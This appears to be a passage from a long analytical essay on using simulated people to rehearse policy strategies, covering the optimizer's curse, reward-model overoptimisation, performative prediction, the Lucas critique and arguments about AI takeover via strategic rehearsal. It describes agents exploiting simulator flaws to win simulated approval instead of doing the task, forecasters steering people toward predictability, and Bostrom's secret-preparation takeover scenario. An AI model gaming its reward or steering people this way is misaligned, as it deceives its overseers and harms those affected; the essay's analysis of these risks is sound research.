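More search always helps a little when errors are bell-shaped, but it can do harm when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that one plan in 10,000 triggers a bug, which replaces the plan's score with a huge number unrelated to its value. A planner that searches 1,000 plans probably misses the bug, and its choice is worth 2.9 on average. With 10,000 plans, the average falls to 1.4. With 100,000, it is almost zero, because the planner almost certainly finds the bug and picks a plan no better than a random one.

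*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for training. If errors are heavy-tailed, a program can reach arbitrarily high scores while being hardly more useful than before, even when training penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimisation can keep adding real value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows why independence matters by constructing a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest errors, so selecting harder on the score lowers the true value. A simulated public might create such a case if it believed false promises that a real public would see through and punish.

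Errors that affect every plan equally do less harm, because they shift all the scores together and can't change which plan wins. Suppose the simulator's error has a variance of 9, as in the table's last two rows, but 8 of that comes from an error shared by every plan, such as voters who are too cheerful in general. Only the remaining variance of 1 affects the choice, so the best-looking of 1,000 plans is worth 2.3 again instead of 1.0.

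An error that affects only some plans is more dangerous than one that affects them all. If simulated voters overreact to leaflets, every plan with a leaflet scores too high, and the highest-scoring plans may all include one. Comparing more leaflets in the simulator wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Optimising a learned reward

Chatbot developers have measured this problem carefully. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, trained a chatbot to score well on a small one, and checked the results with the large one.

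They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot's original and optimised behaviour. The true score R followed one of two curves:

- *Picking the best of n answers:* R = d(α − βd)
- *Reinforcement learning:* R = d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly it then curves downward. For the best of n answers, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

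Independent, bell-shaped errors can't produce this decline, as the formula m/√(1 + σ²) shows, so the reward model's errors must have had a more harmful form. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. If M is the number of human comparisons and K the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once M limits the gain, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Doubling the gain then requires raising M to about its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The rule closely fitted the results of tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, which used a large model in place of people.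 A ministry that trains a strategist on simulated approval has the same problem, but with far fewer real reactions to learn from.

### Defences and what they give up

Researchers who train programs in learned simulators, mostly for robots and games, have developed several ways to make exploitation harder. Each does this by ruling out some plans, including some good ones.

- *Ensembles.* Janner and colleagues trained several simulators on different samples of the data and picked one at random for each step, so a trick that fooled only one of them would often fail. Averaging helps as well. Nine simulators with independent errors of 3 have a combined error of 1, which raises the value of the winner among 1,000 plans from 1.0 to 2.3. The price is more computation and the loss of good plans that only one simulator judges correctly.

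- *Penalties for uncertainty.* Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r with r − λu, where u estimates how wrong the simulator may be about an action and λ sets the degree of caution. If u is never too small, the penalised score is a lower bound on the real one, so the program can't be disappointed on average. The program may still take a few risky steps if they pay well enough. But caution can be expensive. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when its data include it.

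- *Short simulations.* A program can start from a recorded real situation and simulate only a few steps. For a one-legged hopping robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by lengthening the simulations from 1 to 15 steps during training. Simulations of 200 steps did worse, although the simulator was still fairly accurate, and 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short simulations they saw little sign of exploitation, and simulated scores were usually lower than real ones. The method needs real records from every stage of the task, so it can't take a ministry into a stage of a dispute that nobody has recorded.

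- *Staying near human behaviour.* The Diplomacy programs used this method. It keeps the planner where the simulator has data, and it excludes moves that people never make. Gao and colleagues tried a similar penalty on their chatbot, and in their setting it worked no better than stopping the training early.

- *Fresh real data.* Ha and Schmidhuber suggest repeating a cycle in which the program acts in the real environment, the researchers retrain the simulator on the results, and the program trains in it again. Each exploit then fails once in reality, and the next simulator can include the failure. In a video game a failure costs nothing, but a ministry that tried a trick on a real union could lose its trust for years.

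This works against the purpose of rehearsal, which is to find strategies that nobody has tried. AlphaZero could safely abandon human habits because its simulator contained no errors. A planner with a learned simulator has to stay close to past experience or gather new experience.

### What a planner would find first in simulated people

The agreeableness of simulated people is probably the easiest flaw for a planner to find, because it is large and almost any plan can use it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, customers played by GPT-4o were polite in 49% of their turns, compared with 15% for real customers. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a program can exploit this tendency by learning to win the simulated user's approval instead of doing the task. A negotiator trained on an overly agreeable simulated union might learn to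 explain its offer at length and then ask whether everyone agrees.

Sensitivity to wording is a smaller flaw on average, but a planner can search through a great many wordings. If the ministry compares 10,000 versions of one announcement, the real differences between them are probably tiny, and the simulator's errors may be several times larger, as in the last two rows of the table on the optimizer's curse. A few phrases may also have enormous effects, like the fake administrator's command that shifted alliances between models playing Diplomacy. Checking that the simulated answers look realistic might not expose either problem, since Li and Ji found that realism was a poor guide to how accurately a simulation predicts effects.

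*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment much like the one with *Doom*. The researchers trained two customer-service agents with simulated customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2. The first agent's customers ran at a temperature of 0.1, which made them predictable, and the second's ran at 1.0, which made them more varied. Ordinary code checked whether the agents had made the right changes to a database, so they couldn't raise their scores by flattering a judge. The first agent scored higher in training. When the researchers tested both agents with customers played by GPT-4.1, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, and the second agent eventually overtook it. The first agent's score did not decline with DeepSeek's customers.

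More realistic simulated people leave a planner less to exploit. The simulator in *MIMESIS* (2026) learned from human conversations and from 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, a much more general model, in tests with nine other simulated users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) offers stronger evidence because it includes a test with people. Its method makes simulated users less cooperative, in ways drawn from real dialogues. In 239 conversations with people, agents trained on these users succeeded 23% more often than the baseline and took 45% fewer unwanted actions. Both methods need records of real conversations, which the ministry mostly lacks.

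### Blind spots that models share

Flaws that many language models share are the hardest to catch, because a second model may also give a bad plan a high score. Suppose the best of 1,000 plans scores 10.3 in a simulator with an error of 3, and the ministry scores it again in another simulator of the same quality. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the second score will average 1.0, which is the plan's true value, and the ministry will see the problem. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second score will average 8.4, and the ministry would take this as confirmation of a plan that is still worth 1.0. Ensembles help little, since averaging nine such simulators raises the winning plan's true value only from 1.0 to 1.1.

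Nobody has measured this correlation for simulated responses to political strategies. It may well be high, because developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods to make them helpful. In *LOGIGEN*, a model from a different company did expose the agent's tricks, which gives some reason for hope.

Even a partly independent check is better than none, but researchers often leave it out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefits of their recommendations with a model fitted to past data, which can show large benefits where none exist. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests choosing a plan with the later check in mind, giving up some predicted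 value for a better chance that the check will confirm an improvement.

The most reliable check is a trial with real people, and a simulator can help choose which plans to try. Suppose the ministry pilots the 20 highest-scoring of its 1,000 plans and measures each one's true value exactly. With a simulator error of 3, the best of the 20 is worth about 2.5 on average, compared with 1.0 for the simulator's first choice and 1.9 for the best of 20 plans piloted at random. Real pilots are less exact, and few ministries could run 20 of them for a fuel tax.

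## How people change in response to a strategy

A pilot measures how people respond to a plan that is new to them and few others have heard of. Once the ministry adopts the plan nationwide, drivers learn what to expect from it, and the hauliers' union works out what the ministry will do next. Both may then stop behaving as they did in the pilot. This change is called reflexivity, and a simulator can miss it even if it reproduces everything people did in the past.

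### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, the leading economic forecasting models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for choosing a policy.

Suppose unemployment falls by half a point for each point of inflation that people did not expect:

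unemployment = 5% − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose inflation has varied a little around 2% for decades, and everyone expects 2%. An economist studying this period finds that unemployment was 4.5% in years with 3% inflation and 5.5% in years with 1%. The line "unemployment = 6% − ½ × inflation" fits perfectly, so the economist advises the government to aim for 6% inflation.

| Inflation | What people expect | The fitted line predicts | Actual unemployment |
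|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 6%, at first | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 6%, once people are used to it | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The government lowers unemployment by two points for a while, but then unemployment returns to its old level and inflation is 6%. In Lucas's version, sellers who see their own price rise can't tell whether customers want more of their product or all prices are going up, so they produce somewhat more. When they expect all prices to rise, they have no reason to produce more.

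More records from the 2% years would make the line more precise without improving the advice. Lucas wrote the general problem as

next state = F(state, action, θ(λ)) + chance,

where λ is the rule by which the government picks its actions and θ describes how people behave. Because θ depends on λ, records made under one rule reveal people's behaviour only under that rule. Forecasters got by because they kept adjusting their equations after each error, which let them follow changes in behaviour without being able to predict them.

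The error can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had analysed it as if firms expected it to last for ever, but firms that know the credit will soon end hurry to buy. Lucas's figures imply that if the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on raises the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard estimate. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with realistic delays.

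A simulator trained on records of French drivers would underestimate how much they respond to a permanent fuel tax. Most past changes in fuel prices came from the oil market, and drivers could hope they would reverse. A permanent tax gives people a reason to buy a smaller car or change jobs, and the records would contain few examples of people doing so in response to fuel prices.

Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Lucas accepted that people usually adapt slowly, though an explicitly temporary tax can change their behaviour at once. Some Keynesian economists later tested for the shifts he described and doubted that they explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that past relationships remain usable for small policy changes, which the public would take a long time to notice. That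 helps a ministry adjusting its tax by a cent, but a planner looking for something better than past practice will mostly propose larger changes.

One early remedy, in *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models*, was to rerun the models with expectations that respond to the new rule. This works if people form expectations rationally, as the method assumes.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

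The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that made it wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). His favourite illustration was Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes takes a train to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. Moriarty will kill Holmes if they get off at the same station. If Moriarty predicts Dover, Holmes should choose Canterbury, but if Moriarty predicts that, Holmes should choose Dover, and so on endlessly.

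Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the problem in 1944 with a payoff matrix, which Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) describes. Moriarty gets 100 for killing Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if Holmes slips away at Canterbury. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. His average payoff is

- 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40 if Holmes goes to Dover, and
- 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury.

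Holmes gains nothing from knowing these odds. His best plan is to get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6, giving him a 52% chance of survival. Both men could safely publish their probabilities, but a prediction of which station either man will choose fails once the other hears it.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a published forecast can be correct even though people react to it. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast is correct if p = R(p), which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose a party's vote share is

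R(p) = 0.40 + 0.2p,

because some voters like to back a winner. If a newspaper publishes 30%, the party gets 46%, and if it publishes 60%, the party gets 52%. Solving p = 0.40 + 0.2p gives p = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% confirms itself. A fixed point exists whenever R is continuous and both forecast and outcome lie between 0 and 1. On a square graph, a curve drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to cross the diagonal somewhere.

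Finding that point is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. For elections, even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, report that researchers disagree about how strongly polls move voters towards the leading party or the trailing one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics also think real reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 proofs hardly ever apply.

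Publishing an honest forecast can make it wrong. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which a confident forecast makes the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate would have a 70% chance of winning with no forecast, publishing 70% lowers the chance to 66.8%. The forecast that matches the candidate's chance after publication is 67.5%.

There may also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and customers in a bank run are trackers. Protesters are often trackers. If they block roads only when they expect others to join them, either a forecast of empty roundabouts or a forecast of a national blockade might come true. A ministry that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer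 one to the other.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. Their opening example is a bank whose model rates a customer as likely to default. The bank charges that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The data the bank collects therefore depend on the model it uses. If D(θ) stands for the data that follow from using model θ, there are two ways for a model to be good:

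- A *stable* model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data would return the same model.
- An *optimal* model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that it would produce.

In general, neither implies the other. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to roadblocks. Suppose publishing a forecast f for a rural town changes the probability of a roadblock there to 0.6 + 0.2f, because the forecast helps protesters find one another. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a roadblock and 0 if there isn't.

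| | Forecast | Resulting probability of a roadblock | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates because exaggeration causes more roadblocks, which makes the town more predictable and lowers the model's error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. A strategist rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict, even if the ministry wanted fewer roadblocks.

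The usual way to deal with changing behaviour is to retrain the model on fresh data, much as Ha and Schmidhuber suggested for learned simulators. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how much the error's slope can change with the model or the data. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than a point. In the election example, ε is 0.2, and a newspaper that first forecasts 30% and then publishes each result as its next forecast would publish 46%, 49.2% and 49.8%. If voters reacted against forecasts so strongly that R(p) = 1.1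 − 1.2p, a first forecast of 40% would lead to results of 62%, 36% and 67%, and the swings would keep growing.

When people react abruptly to forecasts, there may be no stable model. Suppose the police prevent any roadblock with a forecast probability of at least 50% and ignore the rest. If the model forecasts 100%, the police prevent the roadblock, and retraining lowers the forecast to 0%. The police then do nothing, the roadblock goes up, and retraining raises the forecast to 100% again, so the forecast never settles. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who may randomise can still make predictions that match outcomes on average, however abrupt the reactions. But such predictions can be useless for making decisions. In this example, a random mix of forecasts just above and just below 50% would match the average outcome but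 wouldn't help decide where to send the police.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a model can be far from optimal even when retraining no longer changes it. Suppose the ministry's model predicts that the hauliers will settle only after a strike, so the ministry never makes a serious offer before one. The hauliers learn that striking is the only way to get an offer. Each year's data then match the model's prediction, and the ministry never finds out what an early offer would have achieved.

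The optimal model is the better goal for a strategist, with error measured against the ministry's own aims. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people adapt strategically to a published rule, the optimal model is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side moves first and chooses its move by anticipating the other's response. To find this move in simulation, the ministry needs simulated people who respond to rules that nobody has tried.

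### Whether language-model agents escape the critique

Some researchers think language models can supply such people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older agents because they can reason about a change in their environment instead of following fixed rules. A simulated driver who reads that a tax will last only a year can decide to keep the old car, even without records of such a tax. This is an advantage over the line fitted to the 2% years.

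The early evidence that simulated people adapt to a new policy as real people would is weaker than the argument for expecting it. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) reports that adaptive agents based on a language model forecast infections and unemployment more accurately than the alternatives it tested. But Lucas's point was that accurate forecasts are little evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. *EconAI* (2026) comes closer to testing a new situation. The researchers told simulated American households about the national emergency of March 2020 and changed nothing else. The households began to save as a precaution, and simulated unemployment rose sharply and then fell only part of the way back, as it did in reality. However, language models are trained on a great deal of text about 2020, so the result may be due to leakage from the training data.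 *LLM Economist* lets its simulated workers vote periodically on who sets their taxes, and presents this as a way to mitigate the Lucas critique. The votes allow the rules to change, but they can't show that the simulated workers adapt to each rule as real ones would.

The best direct test so far is *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), which has 32 prediction tasks built from six American household surveys. About half involve a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, including the 2001 tax rebates, the 2008 stimulus payments and the loss of a job. The baseline for these tasks assumes that households don't react at all.

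| Model | Error below the baseline, ordinary tasks | Error below the baseline, policy and shock tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The figures cover numerical answers, such as how much a household spent. The models did about as well after a change as without one, which counts against the idea that they can only reproduce past behavior. Huang and colleagues also trained a small model on the ordinary tasks alone, and its predictions for the policy tasks improved too.

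But the gains are modest, and they may partly come from predicting households' spending in general rather than their reaction to the policy. Li and Ji's climate study showed that performance on those two tasks can differ widely. The payments of 2001 and 2008 are also well documented in training text. Above all, a one-off cheque gives people little reason to change how they plan. Lucas was concerned with rules that last long enough for people to plan around them, and few of these tasks involve such rules.

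Huang and colleagues' results also suggest the opposite error, that simulated people may adapt too readily. When the tasks asked for households' beliefs, such as the probabilities they gave to different inflation rates, no model predicted the answers better than the assumption that beliefs stay the same. People repeated their previous answer exactly in 26.9% of cases, and the models underestimated this persistence. Because language models are trained on economics textbooks, a simulated home-care nurse may revise her expectations as an economist would. A ministry that tested a rebate announcement on such simulated nurses would expect people to take the rebate into account at once, but Douenne and Fabre found that information barely changed what French people believed about their own losses.

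Other simulators still copy behaviour from records. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households to imitate survey data. The households' range of spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, and the simulator's forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. Its forecasts were less accurate at sudden turning points such as 2020. In a simulated epidemic, a language model that tested tax policies in the simulator before choosing one achieved 10.29% higher GDP than a model that chose without testing. That gain exists only in the simulator, where households apply habits learned under past taxes to untried ones.

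Text written under old rules also gives a model little help in predicting tricks that people have yet to invent. Human players in Salesforce's tax game trapped one another in corners, and real hauliers might register their lorries abroad or find a definition in the tax law that exempts them.

A ministry could at least check whether its simulated drivers respond to expectations. It could run the simulation twice, announcing the same tax as permanent in one run and as ending after a year in the other, and changing nothing else. If the simulated drivers are just as likely to replace their cars in both runs, the simulation has the fault that Lucas described. If they respond differently, the ministry still needs to check the size of the difference against real drivers.

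### Opponents who rehearse too

Voters may take years to adapt to a strategy, but unions and rival governments employ staff to predict what the other side will do. Suppose a ministry's best plan in simulation is to offer hauliers a rebate of €500 per lorry and raise it to €1,000 if they strike for ten days. The simulated union accepts the first offer because it has no information about the second. A real union that discovers the plan would strike, because its members would lose €300 per lorry during the strike but still end up with €700 instead of €500. The ministry would then pay twice as much as it expected.

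A union can work out a ministry's plan by buying access to the same language model, giving it the public facts and simulating the ministry. This works better the more closely the ministry follows its own simulator's advice. Rivals can also copy a plan that succeeds. For example, an announcement that wins voters because it sounds more candid than the others loses that advantage when every party uses the same wording.

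If the simulated union has its own simulator, the ministry has to simulate a union that simulates the ministry, which is the same problem Holmes and Moriarty faced. Watching the opponent's past moves may not solve it. Game theorists have proved that in some repeated games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict one another from observed actions, because each changes its behaviour after seeing what the other did.

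When two sides can see how each other decides, their expectations can create the outcome. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) studies this in *open-source game theory*, which analyses agents that can read one another's decision procedures. It lists research on how both peace and conflict can arise as self-fulfilling prophecies, and argues that this may happen even when institutions are only partly visible to each other. Two governments that rehearse with similar models might each find that the other is likely to attack first and prepare in ways that make the prediction true, though a prediction of restraint might have come true as well.

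### Plans that survive being known

Some plans lose their value when the other side learns of them. Inflation lowers unemployment only while it is unexpected, and the ministry's second offer works only while it stays hidden. A simulator whose characters don't know about such a plan will overrate it, and real people learn from each use to expect the next one.

An equilibrium strategy loses nothing when it becomes known, because the other side is already responding as well as it can. It often involves randomising, so the ministry could publish how often inspectors check lorries for untaxed fuel and keep only the schedule secret. Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects against every opponent, and if there are several equilibria, the two sides may expect different ones.

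A credible commitment works better when people know about it. If the hauliers were certain that the ministry would never pay more than €500, a strike could only cost them money. But a promise alone would not convince them, because the ministry would be tempted to pay after ten days of empty supermarkets. A law that fixed the rebate and took months to amend would be more convincing. Lucas similarly concluded that governments that want to predict how citizens will respond to economic policy should take them "into their confidence" and follow rules that people understand.

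The ministry can test whether a promising plan depends on surprise by running it again with its full text in every character's prompt. A plan that scores well only in the first run relies on secrecy. Scoring well in the second run is weaker evidence that the plan would work without secrecy, because an agreeable simulated union may read about the €1,000 and still accept €500. The ministry could instead train a separate program solely to beat the plan, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, rather than ask a language model to play the union.

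People may also not believe a commitment that a government announces. Drivers who get a leaflet about next year's rebate have to trust the government that is taxing them. If the government paid the rebate before the tax began, they could see the money in their bank accounts.

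## What rehearsal contributes to arguments about AI takeover

Some writers on AI fear that a system could seize power by out-planning governments, much as AlphaZero outplays chess champions. AlphaZero got its skill from millions of practice games, and politics offers nothing comparable. Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain where the AI would get its practice, and one possible answer is that it would rehearse with simulated people.

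### Bostrom's strategist

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. One is strategizing, or planning and forecasting well enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opponents. Others include hacking, persuasion and improving its own intelligence. In his takeover scenario, an AI that is good at improving itself gains the other superpowers, prepares in secret and then acts openly. He assumes that it would not choose a plan that people today can already tell would fail.

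In this account, an AI gains its strategic skill through self-improvement. Self-improvement can plausibly produce skills that a computer can test. A program that rewrites itself to be better at chess or hacking can check the new version within minutes, but it has no similar way to check whether the new version is better at outwitting a government cabinet.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom describes a way an AI could rehearse. It might create trillions of simulated people, put them in different situations and study their reactions to learn about human psychology and society. He raises this as a moral danger, because simulations that detailed might be conscious and suffer. They would be far more detailed than a language model with a persona prompt, so the flaws of today's simulated voters don't show that these simulations would be inaccurate. But to simulate how a particular minister would respond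 to a threat, the AI would need facts about that minister that may not appear in any document.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without experiments. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that no mind could work out how ageing happens just by thinking about existing data. He thinks simulation is no shortcut either, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and testing it against reality still takes as long as the real process does.

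AlphaGo Zero's success, published later that year, shows that Kelly's objection does not apply to Go. The program could replace experience with computation because the rules of Go describe the game completely. The objection applies much better to institutions. For example, checking the simulated Federal Reserve against enough real decisions will take years.

But the objection is weaker when the question is who would win a contest. Governments can't run experiments on coups or wars either, and a prime minister may face only two or three serious crises in a career. Even an imperfect simulator would give an AI an advantage if it left the AI better prepared than opponents who have had little practice.

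### How much room there is above trained people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) deny that an AI could gain much of an advantage in this way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that self-improvement wouldn't give it much of an advantage either, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system and can't be removed by improving its design.

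Narayanan and Kapoor's most testable claim is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that chance causes most of the remaining error and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, quotes this claim and treats it as a test case.

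For forecasting, a standard formula makes the idea precise. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Skill can reduce only the first term. If a government has a 30% chance of falling and an analyst says 40%, the expected error is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21, only slightly better.

But the second term is fixed only for a given amount of information. Someone who learns that two parties have secretly agreed to bring the government down might put the chance at 95%, and the unavoidable error would drop to about 0.05. An AI may have an advantage because it can read so much. When Alexander asked one forecasting system about the chances of halving the rate of colds by 2040, the system answered in five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources.

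A small advantage in accuracy can also add up. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent contests has an 89% chance of winning most of them. One company founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, partly by betting on far more questions than a person could research. It could not do this again because it had already taken most of the easy money. In a takeover, this kind of advantage would help more with slowly gathering money or influence than with winning one decisive confrontation.

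### The forecasting contests of 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, according to the news agency AFP. No AI had won the Cup before, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. A bot that came third in the spring had fallen to about 40th partway through the summer.

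*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
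| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either side could really be about six points better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result with a different test, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, where both teams forecast the same recent events.

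Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not go far beyond trained people. These results don't refute that, since AI could catch up with people without going far beyond them. But the bots closed a gap of 20 points in about a year and have shown no sign of levelling off so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have already falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will, and compares them with the history of chess. Chess programs did pass the best players and keep improving, but they could practise in a perfect simulator. Forecasters have to learn from real outcomes, so the comparison is partly circular. Alexander expects the answer within two years.

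Persuasion is harder to test because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. Simulated audiences avoid that problem, but persuading them is weak evidence of being able to persuade real people.

### From forecasting to strategy

A good forecaster is not necessarily a good strategist, because most contest questions ask whether something will happen, whereas a strategist needs to know what will happen if it acts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The institute's experts thought in November 2026 that the systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Vivalt's results on economics experiments are more encouraging, but those forecasts concerned planned interventions, not moves against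 an opponent.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose governments usually offer rebates only when protests are already likely. "If the government offers a rebate, there will probably be protests" may then be true even though rebates calm people down. Researchers at the institute use *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building civilisations, to study whether AI can distinguish the effects of a decision from the conditions that prompted it. They can load a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which is impossible with a real country.

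Strategy also differs from forecasting in that strategists have to work out which options exist and which questions matter, while forecasters are given a question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by leading AI agents. This is a finding about 2026, not a permanent limit, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

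If they are right, progress in forecasting contests may be weak evidence of strategic skill, because every contest question eventually gets a clear answer. Rehearsal could in principle give an open-ended strategic task a score too, since a simulated government either falls or survives, and a program can learn from that result. But the score shows only that the plan works in the simulator, and a program that trains on it may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

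### Other ways to learn strategy

Rehearsal is not the only way to acquire strategic skill. An AI could start with history, which records how real leaders behaved when the stakes were high. Language models have already read much of it. But history shows only one outcome of each situation, and people draw conflicting lessons from it. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

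Scored forecasts provide a correction that historians rarely get. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) describes a small model that the company Mantic trained to forecast. The model is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic used it to make 100,000 forecasts of large American companies' revenue and earnings under 50 yes-or-no scenarios.

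That is close to the "what if" questions a strategist asks, but only the question in each pair whose condition comes true can be scored. The feedback is also noisy. For events with a probability near 50%, distinguishing a forecaster who is always off by δ from a perfect one takes roughly 4/δ² questions, which is 400 for an error of 10 percentage points and 1,600 for an error of 5.

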